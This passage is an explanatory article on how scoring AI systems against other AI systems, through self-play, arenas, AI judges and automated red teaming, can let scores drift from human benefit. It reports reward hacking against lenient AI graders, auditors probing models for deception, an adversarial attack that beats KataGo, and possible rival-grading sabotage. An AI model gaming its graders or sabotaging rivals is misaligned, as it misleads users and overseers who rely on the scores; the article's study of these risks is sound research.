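# Alignment drift when AI systems are evaluated mainly against other AI systems

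## What does it mean to score AI systems against other AI systems?

Evaluating an AI system means giving it tasks and scoring the results. For a long time, evaluators usually compared the results with answers people had settled beforehand, such as the answer to a sum or the correct label for a photograph. That is harder with large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, because people ask them for business plans, medical advice and short stories, and no answer key exists for a short story. So developers increasingly use other AI systems to score them. They have a model play against a copy of itself, rank it against a rival, or have another model grade its answers.

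Scoring AI systems against other AI systems could cause alignment drift, in which repeated selection or training widens the gap between a system's score and its value to people. A model could keep winning while its users gain nothing more or are worse off. Whether that happens depends on which systems compete, who or what grades them, and what the winner gets, all of which differ considerably across five settings.

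### The five settings

The oldest way to score AI systems against other AI systems is self-play, in which a system trains by competing with copies or earlier versions of itself, or by being graded by them. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the 1990s, and AlphaZero later learned chess, shogi and Go with no human data, as *SPADE* (2026) recounts. The rules of a board game determine who won, but a short story has no such rules, so something else has to grade it. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a model for this. Two copies of a small language model act as Challenger and Solver. The Challenger writes tasks, the Solver answers them, and a third model, the Judge, gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. Training rewards the Solver for high scores and the Challenger for tasks on which the Solver's average score is low, with a deduction for near-duplicate tasks. No person writes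 tasks or marks answers while the loop runs, though the Judge started as an off-the-shelf scoring model whose training data included human preferences.

Other self-play systems use a check outside the models. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model sets itself coding tasks because a computer can verify the answers. Most self-play with language models is limited to fields like code and mathematics for the same reason, according to *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026).

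An arena is a ranking built from many head-to-head comparisons between models. The best known, Arena (formerly LMArena), grew out of a research project at UC Berkeley and reports more than 5 million monthly users. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena's *How It Works* says the company shares some of this feedback with model developers. Because people do the grading, a developer who wants a high rank has to win their votes. The ranking matters both to voters and to people who use it to choose a model without ever voting.

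An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares the output of other models, a practice researchers also call LLM-as-a-judge. A judge may look at one answer, a pair or a longer list, and it may or may not have a correct answer to check against (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, 2025). A judge without a correct answer is called reference-free. In HealthBench, an OpenAI test made of 5,000 health conversations, each answer is marked against criteria written by physicians rather than against other answers. When the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs the test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the marking, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model therefore does well by meeting the criteria as GPT-4.1 applies them, and patients and those who look after them have a stake in the result.

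Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults, and in automated red teaming an AI system does the attacking. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses three models. A researcher briefly describes a situation, and an auditor model acts it out, simulating the tools the target model can use and sometimes rolling the conversation back to try another approach. The target responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. *Inspect Petri*, from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains the tool, lists over 170 ready-made situations. The auditor searches for bad behaviour such as deception, and the developer wants the target to show as little of it as possible. If the search misses something, the first people to encounter it will be users of the released model or people those users deal with.

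In a machine-only market, AI agents act for both sides, or set all the prices, without a person deciding each trade. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) ran one for a week among 69 of the company's staff. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting the people they represented. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the staff then exchanged the goods. An agent's score in such a market is the prices it gets, not a grade from an examiner, and the other agents determine those prices by accepting or refusing offers. The results affect the people the agents represent and, in a larger market, anyone who has to pay the going price.

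### Comparison and grading

"AI evaluated against AI" can mean that a system competes with other AI systems, or that another AI system grades it. An evaluation can easily have one without the other, though people often conflate them. Arena compares systems using human votes, while HealthBench uses an AI to grade each response on its own. GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis built on an OpenAI set of 220 tasks from 44 occupations, combines comparison with AI grading. A judge drawn from a panel of three leading models ranks two submissions for the same task without knowing which models made them.

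| Example | Compares models with each other | AI does the grading | What the grade rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Yes | No | The voter's preference |
| HealthBench | No | Yes | Criteria that physicians wrote |
| GDPval-AA | Yes | Yes | The judge's view of two submissions |
| HLE-Diamond (1,000 hard exam questions) | No | Yes | A known correct answer |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks on a computer) | No | No | A fixed set of tests for each task |

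The last column matters more for drift than the other two. A relative score, such as a win rate or an arena rating, measures how a system did compared with other systems. An anchored score is tied to something outside the group of AI systems, such as a known correct answer, a physical result, or a human outcome. An AI grader can produce an anchored score. In HLE-Diamond, for example, the judge only has to decide whether an answer matches the known one, which is a much simpler task than deciding whether a legal memo is good.

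The term "anchor" can mislead here. Artificial Analysis anchors GDPval-AA by fixing one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at a rating of 1600, so the scale's reference point is another AI system. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, which is still a relative score. It reflects how often the judges ranked the model's work above its rivals'. One of the tasks asks for a one-page stage plan for a touring band, and the rating does not show whether a crew could set up a stage from that plan.

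### What stands in for human welfare

Human welfare here means what an outcome is worth to the people it affects, including people who take no part in the scoring. Nobody measures this directly, so studies use stand-ins, mainly correctness, human ratings and consumer benefit (roughly, how much buyers gain from a trade).

Project Deal shows how far proxy measures can disagree. Anthropic ran the same market four times, and in two of the runs it randomly gave each person an agent running either its strongest model of the time, Claude Opus 4.5, or its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Haiku's owners did worse financially, but they rated their deals about as fair as Opus's owners did. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, Opus deals averaged 4.05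 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. The sample is small and every participant worked for Anthropic. Still, a researcher who had only the survey would have found nothing wrong. Counting completed trades also misses problems, because the count included a snowboard that one agent bought for an owner who already had an identical one.

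Researchers usually test AI judges against human ratings, and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health. But human ratings depend on how they are collected. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at SummEval, a popular set of human-rated summaries. The original raters judged five summaries side by side on a scale of 1 to 5. Later papers that tested AI judges against those ratings had the judge score summaries alone or in pairs, sometimes on a scale of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one used its own definition of fluency. These differences make agreement between the AI scores and the human ratings hard to interpret.

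### From a score to a trained model

Some scores are published only to inform buyers, and the models stay the same. But a score shapes the next model once a developer uses it to choose which version to release or feeds it back into training. Arena, then called LMArena, told users that the preferences they expressed by voting had changed how developers train models and which ones they release. Researchers also use scores to choose between versions of a model. Chu and colleagues stopped each training run when its average score on either of two groups of benchmarks began to fall, and kept the last version before the fall.

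A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Initial training on a huge body of existing writing sets those probabilities so that the model continues text plausibly. Later training shifts them towards answers that earn a high score, which engineers call the reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three sources of reward: human feedback, answers that a program can check, and rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge marks one at a time.

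People mostly give feedback by choosing between two answers to the same request. Training produces more answers than people could ever judge, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to their choices. This model scores each answer, and developers train it to widen the preferred answer's lead over the other. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) dates the standard version of this method to 2022 and the replacement of human judges with AI ones to 2023. The pairs need not come from people. In J-Zero, one kind of pair simply ranks the Solver's answer above the Challenger's because only the Solver has been trained to answer. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves.

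Where there is a reward, the model writes several answers to one request and gets a reward for each. A common method, group relative policy optimization, then computes for every answer

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

and makes answers with a positive advantage likelier and the rest less likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Suppose four answers earn 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Rewards of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 give exactly the same advantages. So if the answers are otherwise level, a judge's slight but steady lean towards some turn of phrase can push the model as hard as a large difference in quality would. If the judge gives all four the same mark, the model gets no push from the reward.

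Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure used as a target tends to stop measuring well. This can happen without anyone cheating. A score may agree with the thing it stands for on most ordinary answers, but training favors any answer that scores high, including answers on which the two disagree. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this effect when a weak AI grader supplied the reward. The training reward kept rising while scores from a separate reference panel levelled off, and cases where the training grader was more lenient than the panel became more common.

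Gains measured by AI systems do sometimes carry over to human readers. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a model that learned creative writing without human preference data or a stronger model to copy. People preferred its writing to that of the model it started from 70.5% of the time. Because people had no part in producing the reward, their preference is evidence that the gain carried over, at least for that amount of training.

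### Why developers use AI graders, and how much

The plainest reason to use an AI system as the grader is that most tasks leave little choice. A program can check a proof or a piece of code, but "the vast majority of real-world tasks" can't be checked this way, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). Someone has to read the answers, and in specialist fields few people can. An oncologist's time for labelling can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026). For a very different job in *Autorubric* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded 50 steps of training on instruction-following tasks, with about seven criteria per task, for around $12 in total.

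Speed is the other attraction. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a clinical study in which AI judging cut evaluation time by 96% against human experts. Anthropic says Petri lets a researcher test many separate hypotheses about a model with only minutes of hands-on work, and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Early evidence also suggested that the grades were decent. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) summarises the first large tests, in which strong judges agreed with human preferences about as well as people agreed with one another.

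*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four research conferences. The share using an AI judge rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers, about a third of those using an AI judge, checked the judge against human evaluations. Language models classified the papers, and they matched human annotators 95% of the time on whether a paper used an AI judge. Papers with an AI judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to also report human evaluation, after adjusting for year, task and conference, so it isn't clear that AI judges are replacing human evaluation.

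Some AI graders are now trained on scores from other AI graders. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, trains its reward model on the median score given by several leading models.

Public rankings also rely on AI grading. In version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking, five of the nine tests use an AI grader, and those five make up 60% of the index. A smaller share depends on the grader's opinion. In two of the five, worth 25% of the index, the grader compares answers with known correct ones, and a third, a coding test worth 15%, also runs the code against hidden tests. Only one, a set of long office projects worth 15%, has AI judges compare one model's work with another's.

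## What can a relative score show, and what can it not?

A ranking starts from a pile of wins and losses and turns it into one number per system. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each contestant i a strength r_i, and the chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

Contestants of equal strength each win half the time. A lead of 0.5 in strength means winning 62% of the time, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Nobody can see the strengths directly, so a statistician estimates them by picking the values that make the recorded results most likely. The formula is the same whether a "win" is a checkmate, a visitor's vote or an AI judge's verdict.

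Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, use the same formula on a different scale. One unit of strength is about 174 Elo points, so a player who is 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time. Elo also supplied a rule for updating ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted chance of winning)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. With K at 32, a player rated 100 points above the opponent gains about 12 points by winning and loses about 20 by losing. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the average rating in a fixed pool of players never changes, however much better or worse the players get.

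### Changes that all contestants share

The formula contains only the difference between two strengths. If both strengths change by the same constant c, it cancels:

(r_i + c) − (r_j + c) = r_i − r_j

Adding the same constant c to every rating leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, so no number of matches can reveal c. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) makes the ratings sum to zero, because any other total would fit the results equally well.

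This matters because c can stand for something people care about. Suppose models A, B and C have strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0, and 5% of each model's answers contain a misleading claim. All three developers then retrain their models in much the same way, and the share rises to 25% for each. Suppose also that the judges penalize misleading claims enough to lower every model's strength by 0.8.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
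|---|---|---|
| Misleading answers, each model | 5% | 25% |
| Strengths of A, B and C | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.2, −0.3, −0.8 |
| A beats B | 62% | 62% |
| B beats C | 62% | 62% |
| A beats C | 73% | 73% |
| Published ratings (sum to zero) | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |

The leaderboard is the same in both rounds, although users get five times as many misleading answers in the second. The judges disliked those answers, but the win rates would still be 62%, 62% and 73% if the answers had been more persuasive and added 0.8 to every strength, or if the judges had never noticed they were misleading.

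A relative score can show an unequal change. If only B became more misleading and the judges penalized this, B would start losing more often. Keeping old models in the pool can also help reveal a decline. If the judges penalized misleading answers, the round 1 version of A would beat the round 2 version 69% of the time. But if they found those answers persuasive, the round 2 version would win 69% of the time and the decline would look like progress. Pinning one unchanged model at a fixed rating, as Artificial Analysis does in GDPval-AA, has the same limit, because it reveals the decline only if the judges penalize misleading answers.

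### Cycles and copies

Bradley–Terry strengths put all contestants on a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C even more often. Real contests don't always work like this. A judge might prefer whichever answer is better on at least two of three counts: accuracy, tone and brevity. Suppose the answers rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy; C, A, B on tone; and B, C, A on brevity. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, even though the judge applies the same reasonable rule each time.

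No set of strengths can reproduce such a cycle. Under Bradley–Terry, the logarithm of the odds that i beats j is exactly r_i − r_j. Going round the loop gives

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

whatever the strengths are. In a cycle where each model beats the next 99% of the time, the three log-odds are about 4.6 each and add up to 13.8. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that one rating per player can match the true win rates only if this sum is zero for every trio. In rock-paper-scissors, Elo gives all three moves the same rating and predicts an even contest each time, when in fact the winner of every pairing is certain.

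They also found a cycle among real Go programs: a version of AlphaGo that used a value network (which estimates who is winning), a version that used a policy network (which proposes moves), and an older program called Zen.

| Pairing | Actual | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
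| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo favours the wrong program in two of the three pairings. The last column comes from an extension of Elo by Balduzzi and colleagues, which gives each program a few extra numbers for the kinds of opponent it does well or badly against. The extension predicts matches much better than Elo, but it doesn't show which program is best, and in a cycle there may be no best program.

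When there are cycles, a ranking also depends on which systems are entered. In the 99% cycle, A, B and C all deserve the same rating. Adding a second copy of C gives B, which beats C, two easy opponents and gives A, which loses to C, two hard ones. If every pair plays equally often, the fitted Elo ratings now put B about 180 points above A, even though no system plays any differently. These ratings predict that B wins 74% of its games against A, but A actually wins 99% of them. A developer with several similar models in a pool could produce this effect by accident or on purpose.

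Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a remedy called Nash averaging. It finds a mix of contestants that no other mix can beat on average, choosing the most even one if there are several, and scores every contestant against that mix. In the three-way cycle, the mix is a third of each contestant. If a second C joins the pool, the two copies split C's third, and every contestant still scores zero, as it should.

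They tried the same idea on 54 Atari games with 20 players, mostly AI agents but including a human baseline. The human tied with the best agents. They attributed earlier reports of better-than-human play to the collection having too many games that suited the agents. So the choice of tasks can bias a result, just as the choice of opponents can.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that Nash averaging may judge agents on only a few tasks, even when plenty of data exists on the others. Nash averaging also provides no way to weight tasks by importance, so it can't count spotting a drug interaction as more important than writing a limerick. The same paper notes that extra copies can still distort multidimensional Elo. Because all these methods work from win rates, none of them can detect a shared change that leaves the win rates the same.

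### What coevolution researchers found

Computer scientists met these problems in the 1990s. In coevolutionary computing, programs compete, the winners are copied with small random changes, and the process repeats for many generations. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who evolved simulated pursuers and evaders, saw that a pursuer's score was hard to interpret because the evaders were changing too. A flat score could mean that both sides were improving, that both were getting worse, or that neither was changing. Researchers call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. To detect real progress, Cliff and Miller saved the best individual from each generation and played later ones against these ancestors.

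In 2001 Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack studied the problem in models so simple that the experimenter knows how good every player really is. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) uses models of this type to compare a player's objective fitness, which is its real quality, with its subjective fitness, which is how well it does against the opponents it happens to meet.

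In the simplest case, each player in a game is a number and the higher number wins. If two populations both slide from around 90 to around 50, their win rates against each other can stay the same. Win rates also fail when one side gets too far ahead. If every player in one population is above 80 and every player in the other is below 60, everyone on the weaker side scores zero. A 59 then scores the same as a 20, so selection cannot favor the better player. The same thing happens in language-model training when a judge gives every answer the same mark.

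Competition can also settle down too early. In 1998, Sevan Ficici and Pollack described how a contest can reach a stable state, which they called mediocre, where both sides stop innovating. Neither side gains by changing unless the other does, so the scores stay steady and nothing improves. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) still treats this as a main difficulty in sustaining an arms race.

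Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish progress against current opponents, ancient opponents, and new opponents. By their account, no competitive coevolution experiment to date had shown long-term progress against new opponents. The most common outcome was a cycle in which populations repeatedly abandoned and rediscovered the same strategies. That record is discouraging, but failure isn't inevitable. AlphaZero had already reached superhuman strength in chess and Go by playing itself.

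*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) attributes much of the trouble to the lack of a reference point that is stable enough for comparison but keeps getting harder. Old opponents and a more varied pool can each provide part of this. These remedies suit games where winning and quality are the same thing, as they are when the players are numbers. A chatbot wins by getting a judge's approval, and comparing it with many earlier versions can't correct a judge who approves of the wrong things.

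### Shared luck in the economics of tournaments

Economists have studied the same cancellation and mostly like it. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) asked when a firm should pay people by rank instead of by output. In their model, a worker's output is skill, which the worker pays to acquire, plus luck. Two workers compete for a fixed winner's prize and a fixed loser's prize, and the gap between the prizes motivates them. If workers don't mind risk, the right gap produces exactly the same effort as paying for each unit of output, so the choice between the schemes depends on noise and the cost of measurement.

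Suppose some of the luck is personal and some hits everyone, such as a supervisor who marks the whole team harshly. Under pay by output, both kinds affect a worker's income. In a contest the shared part drops out, but the opponent's personal luck comes in. The variances to compare are

pay by output: personal + shared
pay by rank: 2 × personal

so rank is the less noisy measure exactly when shared luck varies more than personal luck. If personal luck has a variance of 16 and shared luck 36, the totals are 52 for output and 32 for rank. If shared luck has a variance of only 4, they are 20 and 32, and a fixed standard would be fairer.

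Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, extended this to larger groups of workers who dislike risk. Individual contracts beat the best tournament when workers face no shared shock, but a tournament does better when the shared shock varies enough. If the group is large enough, an employer who can't see the shock does as well with a tournament as one who can see it and pays individually. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, wrote that "competition per se is worthless." Comparing workers helps only because their results carry information about the conditions they all faced.

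This argument applies directly to AI evaluation. Comparing two models under the same conditions removes the effect of a strict judge or an unusually hard batch of requests. Green and Stokey write each output as the agent's own part plus a shock common to all agents, so the rank order depends only on the agents' own parts. The algebra is the same in the example of the misleading models, and the ranking again removes the common term. In the economists' case, that term is something like regional demand, which no salesperson controls and the employer wants to ignore. But the three models had misleading claims in common, which came from their own training and which users would very much want someone to notice.

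One natural response is to use both relative and absolute scores. Agranov and Tergiman (2011) note in *Incentives and Compensation Schemes* that when some of the luck affecting workers' performance is common to all of them, contracts that combine relative and absolute performance should in theory beat either alone, though earlier empirical results were mixed.

### Sabotage and collusion

Paying by rank tempts contestants to collude in a way that paying by output doesn't. Two equally able contestants each win half the time as long as they put in equal effort, however little. If both agreed to slack off, each would expect the same pay for less work, and the employer would bear the loss. Lazear and Rosen exclude this by assuming that contestants neither communicate nor collude. Sellers face a similar temptation to stop competing on price. But a shared decline can happen without an agreement,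 as in the example of the misleading models, where three developers only had to train in the same way.

A contestant can also win by making a rival look worse. Dugar and Kamei (2025), in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, tested this with 630 experienced vegetable packers in West Bengal. The packers competed in groups of three to fill a basket with tomatoes in three minutes, and a score combining quantity and quality decided the winner. The main treatments split a total prize of 1,400 rupees in different ways, from 600 for the winner and 400 for each of the others to 1,000 for the winner and 200 for each of the others. In some sessions an outside expert counted and rated the tomatoes. In others the packers judged one another's baskets, so they could undercount a rival's tomatoes or mark down their quality.

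When the expert graded the work, bigger prize gaps made people pack more, and nearly all of them chose the steeper scheme when offered a choice. When peers graded it, wider gaps sharply increased both kinds of sabotage, which offset the gains in output. Most workers then chose the more equal scheme, apparently to protect themselves. Dugar and Kamei also describe an earlier laboratory study by Carpenter and colleagues, in which people stuffing envelopes made less effort because they expected their peers to mark them down.

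The packers had a direct stake in one another's marks. An AI model that grades rivals has such a stake only if its training or instructions reward it when they score low, so the experiment is more a warning about design than a prediction. Outside grading didn't fully solve the problem either, because steeper prizes still led people to pack faster and less carefully when the expert graded them.

### Where relative scores do better

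Still, a comparison is often the best measure available. Lazear and Rosen observe that ranking people can be cheaper than measuring each person's output. Firms usually pay salespeople by the sale because sales are easy to count. Executives compete for promotion instead, because their output is hard to count. Much of what people ask language models to do is also hard to measure directly. A reader who has no idea what score out of 100 a short story deserves may still know which of two stories is better.

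Comparisons can also distinguish between systems that are all close to the maximum score on a fixed test, where the remaining differences are too small to mean much. Two models that score 99% and 99.5% on an exam may differ widely on harder work, and a head-to-head contest on that work can show it. Nobody has to write an answer key first, and the contest gets harder whenever a stronger opponent enters.

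In some fields, a relative score is the only kind available. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that agents trained by self-play far beyond human level "can only really be evaluated against each other". They had games like Go in mind, where the whole task is to beat the opponent.

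## Does winning at self-play make a system good for people?

Board games like Go are the easiest case for self-play, since winning is the whole task, and AlphaZero is still the best-known success. KataGo, a later open-source Go program, trains in much the same way. Its neural network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the chance of winning from any position. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe a training loop that goes roughly like this:

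1. Starting from the current position, the program searches through possible continuations, using the network to decide which ones to explore.
2. It plays a move that the search favours, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
3. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search preferred, and its estimates of winning towards the actual result.
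4. The updated network plays the next batch of games.

The search looks further ahead than the network does alone, so the network keeps learning from slightly better play than its own. Its opponent improves at the same rate, which keeps the games hard. A win rate against copies is a relative score, but the rules of Go determine the result of each game, and they stay the same however the players change.

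There is also a mathematical reason to trust self-play here. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Every finite game like this has a value v, where

v = the most I can guarantee myself = the least you can hold me to

A strategy that earns at least v on average against any opponent is called an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, v is zero, and playing each move at random a third of the time breaks even on average, even against an opponent who knows the plan. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that well-designed self-play converges to such a strategy, given enough computing power and memory. A program could then train only against itself and still average at least v against people it has never played.

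### Strength against copies

No program has found an equilibrium strategy for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. Self-play only approximates one, by practising the positions that come up between near-identical players. If both players have the same blind spot, it may never cause either to lose a game.

Wang and colleagues looked for such blind spots in KataGo. They trained an attacker against a frozen copy of the program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its internal values, and it had to play by the rules. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

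The attacker is bad at Go, but it beats KataGo by luring it into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, which is another cycle like those Balduzzi and colleagues found. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own. For one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the other, they used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's usual type of neural network, in case the old design caused the problem. KataGo with its developer's defence never lost to the original attacker, and the defender from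 the nine rounds beat nearly all the attackers it had trained against. However, new attackers beat all three defences, mostly with variants of the ring trick. KataGo is superhuman when it searches about 64 or more positions per move.

| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
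| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round defender | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round defender | 65,536 | 42% |

The 91% attack works differently. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recovering. The attacker that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the defender's computing power. In Simione and Nolfi's terms for coevolution, the defenders made progress against past opponents but not against new ones.

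Since the transformer lost too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the flaw. They suggest that a system that only plays its equals may learn a way of judging whether groups are safe that fails badly on rings. They haven't shown this directly, and the newest KataGo they tested is from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for current versions. The defences also helped somewhat, because attackers generally won less often when the defender searched more. The flaw matters little to someone who uses KataGo to study ordinary games, but it matters much more when somebody has a reason to look for it.

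Something similar happened in Diplomacy, a board game about conquering Europe in which players write their orders secretly and reveal them at once. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play with no human data. In the two-player version, it scored 87% over 26 games against top players, or 78% after a correction for luck. But an agent trained to exploit DORA beat it 90.5% of the time. The researchers didn't find this surprising, since exploiting a fixed opponent is much easier than avoiding being exploitable.

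### Conventions that people don't share

In a zero-sum game, a person's mistakes only help the program. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives two small examples. In a competitive game, the program picks the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, the human plays badly, and the program gets 7. In a cooperative game, the program picks the branch where both would get 8 with a perfect partner, but the human does something else and they get 1.

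Agents that do perfectly in self-play can do badly with a new partner even when that partner makes no mistakes. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. A match earns 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score perfectly. If each then meets an agent from another training run, which has settled on its own lever, they match one time in nine and average 0.11. The 0.9 lever, which agents trained by self-play never choose, is the better choice with a stranger because it's the only one that stands out.

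Carroll and colleagues tested the same problem with people, using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by making and serving onion soup. They compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained with a population of other agents, and agents trained with a model that imitated human players. The model learned from only about 16 recorded human games per kitchen. Sixty people recruited online each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agents trained with the model of human players scored significantly higher than both other types. They led in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other two types in the remaining two.

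The self-play agents had rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they usually acted as if everyone would walk around it in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until they gave way. People learned to work around some of these habits, which may be why the gap was smaller with real people than in simulation.

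Hu and colleagues' main experiment used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and rely on hints. The maximum score is 25. Agents trained by a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with partners from other training runs. One agent might hint at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner would take it to mean "play your second".

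Their fix, other-play, changes what training maximizes. Write J(a, b) for the average score when strategies a and b play together:

self-play: maximize J(a, b)
other-play: maximize the average of J(a, φ(b)) over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged

In Hanabi, the relabellings swap the card colours, which makes a private code based on particular colours useless. Other-play raised the score with unfamiliar partners from 2.52 to 15.32 and barely changed the score with familiar ones. Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board game club play one game with a strong self-play bot and one with an other-play bot. Games with the self-play bot averaged 9.15, and games with the other-play bot averaged 15.75. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 with versions of itself trained from different random starts, so even its score across training runs was a poor guide to how it would do with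 people. But an older bot, written by hand to play well with humans, had averaged about 15, so other-play mostly recovered the performance that self-play had lost.

The full game of Diplomacy has seven players and is still zero-sum overall, but players need temporary allies to do well. In the no-press version players can't talk, so allies have to guess each other's orders, and an order to support another player's move works only if it matches the move exactly. DORA learned a way of playing that worked well only when the rest of the table used it. When Bakhtin and colleagues put one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, DORA scored 11.0%, below the 14.3% that seven equal players would each score. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. Agents from two DORA training runs couldn't work together either, scoring 7.5% and 3.2% when one played among six of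 the other.

Their 2022 paper ties self-play to human behaviour. Bakhtin and colleagues first train a model to imitate human players, then have each player in the self-play games maximize

expected score − λ × (distance from the human model's choice of moves)

where λ sets how strongly to penalize unusual play. A separate comparison showed why the penalty matters: agents that started from human play but trained without it still drifted away from human moves. The agent, Diplodocus, plays with a small λ itself but trains among players with a range of values, so it learns to expect people who play more or less conventionally.

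In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, each game had one agent and six humans who didn't know which player was the agent. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26% and ranked first and third by Elo among the 43 players with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are about four points, so the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, but its lead over DORA is large.

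Varied training is another remedy besides human data. Carroll and colleagues suggested that training one agent on many kitchens might force it to learn more general habits. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to handle many different conventions, and in one kitchen people scored more with it than with an expert human partner. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), agents trained with varied partners in varied kitchens did better than earlier methods in a study where 73 people played with each of six agents.

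But variety produced by self-play can still leave out what a person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes more steps than onion soup. A pool of self-play agents trained for points, which don't measure what a person wants to eat, contains many ways of making onion soup and none of making tomato soup. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, an agent trained on that pool ruins it.

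### When agents stop speaking English

Language is full of conventions, so it is prone to the same failure. In what researchers call language drift, agents that start out writing ordinary language gradually lose its grammar and meaning as they train to complete a task together.

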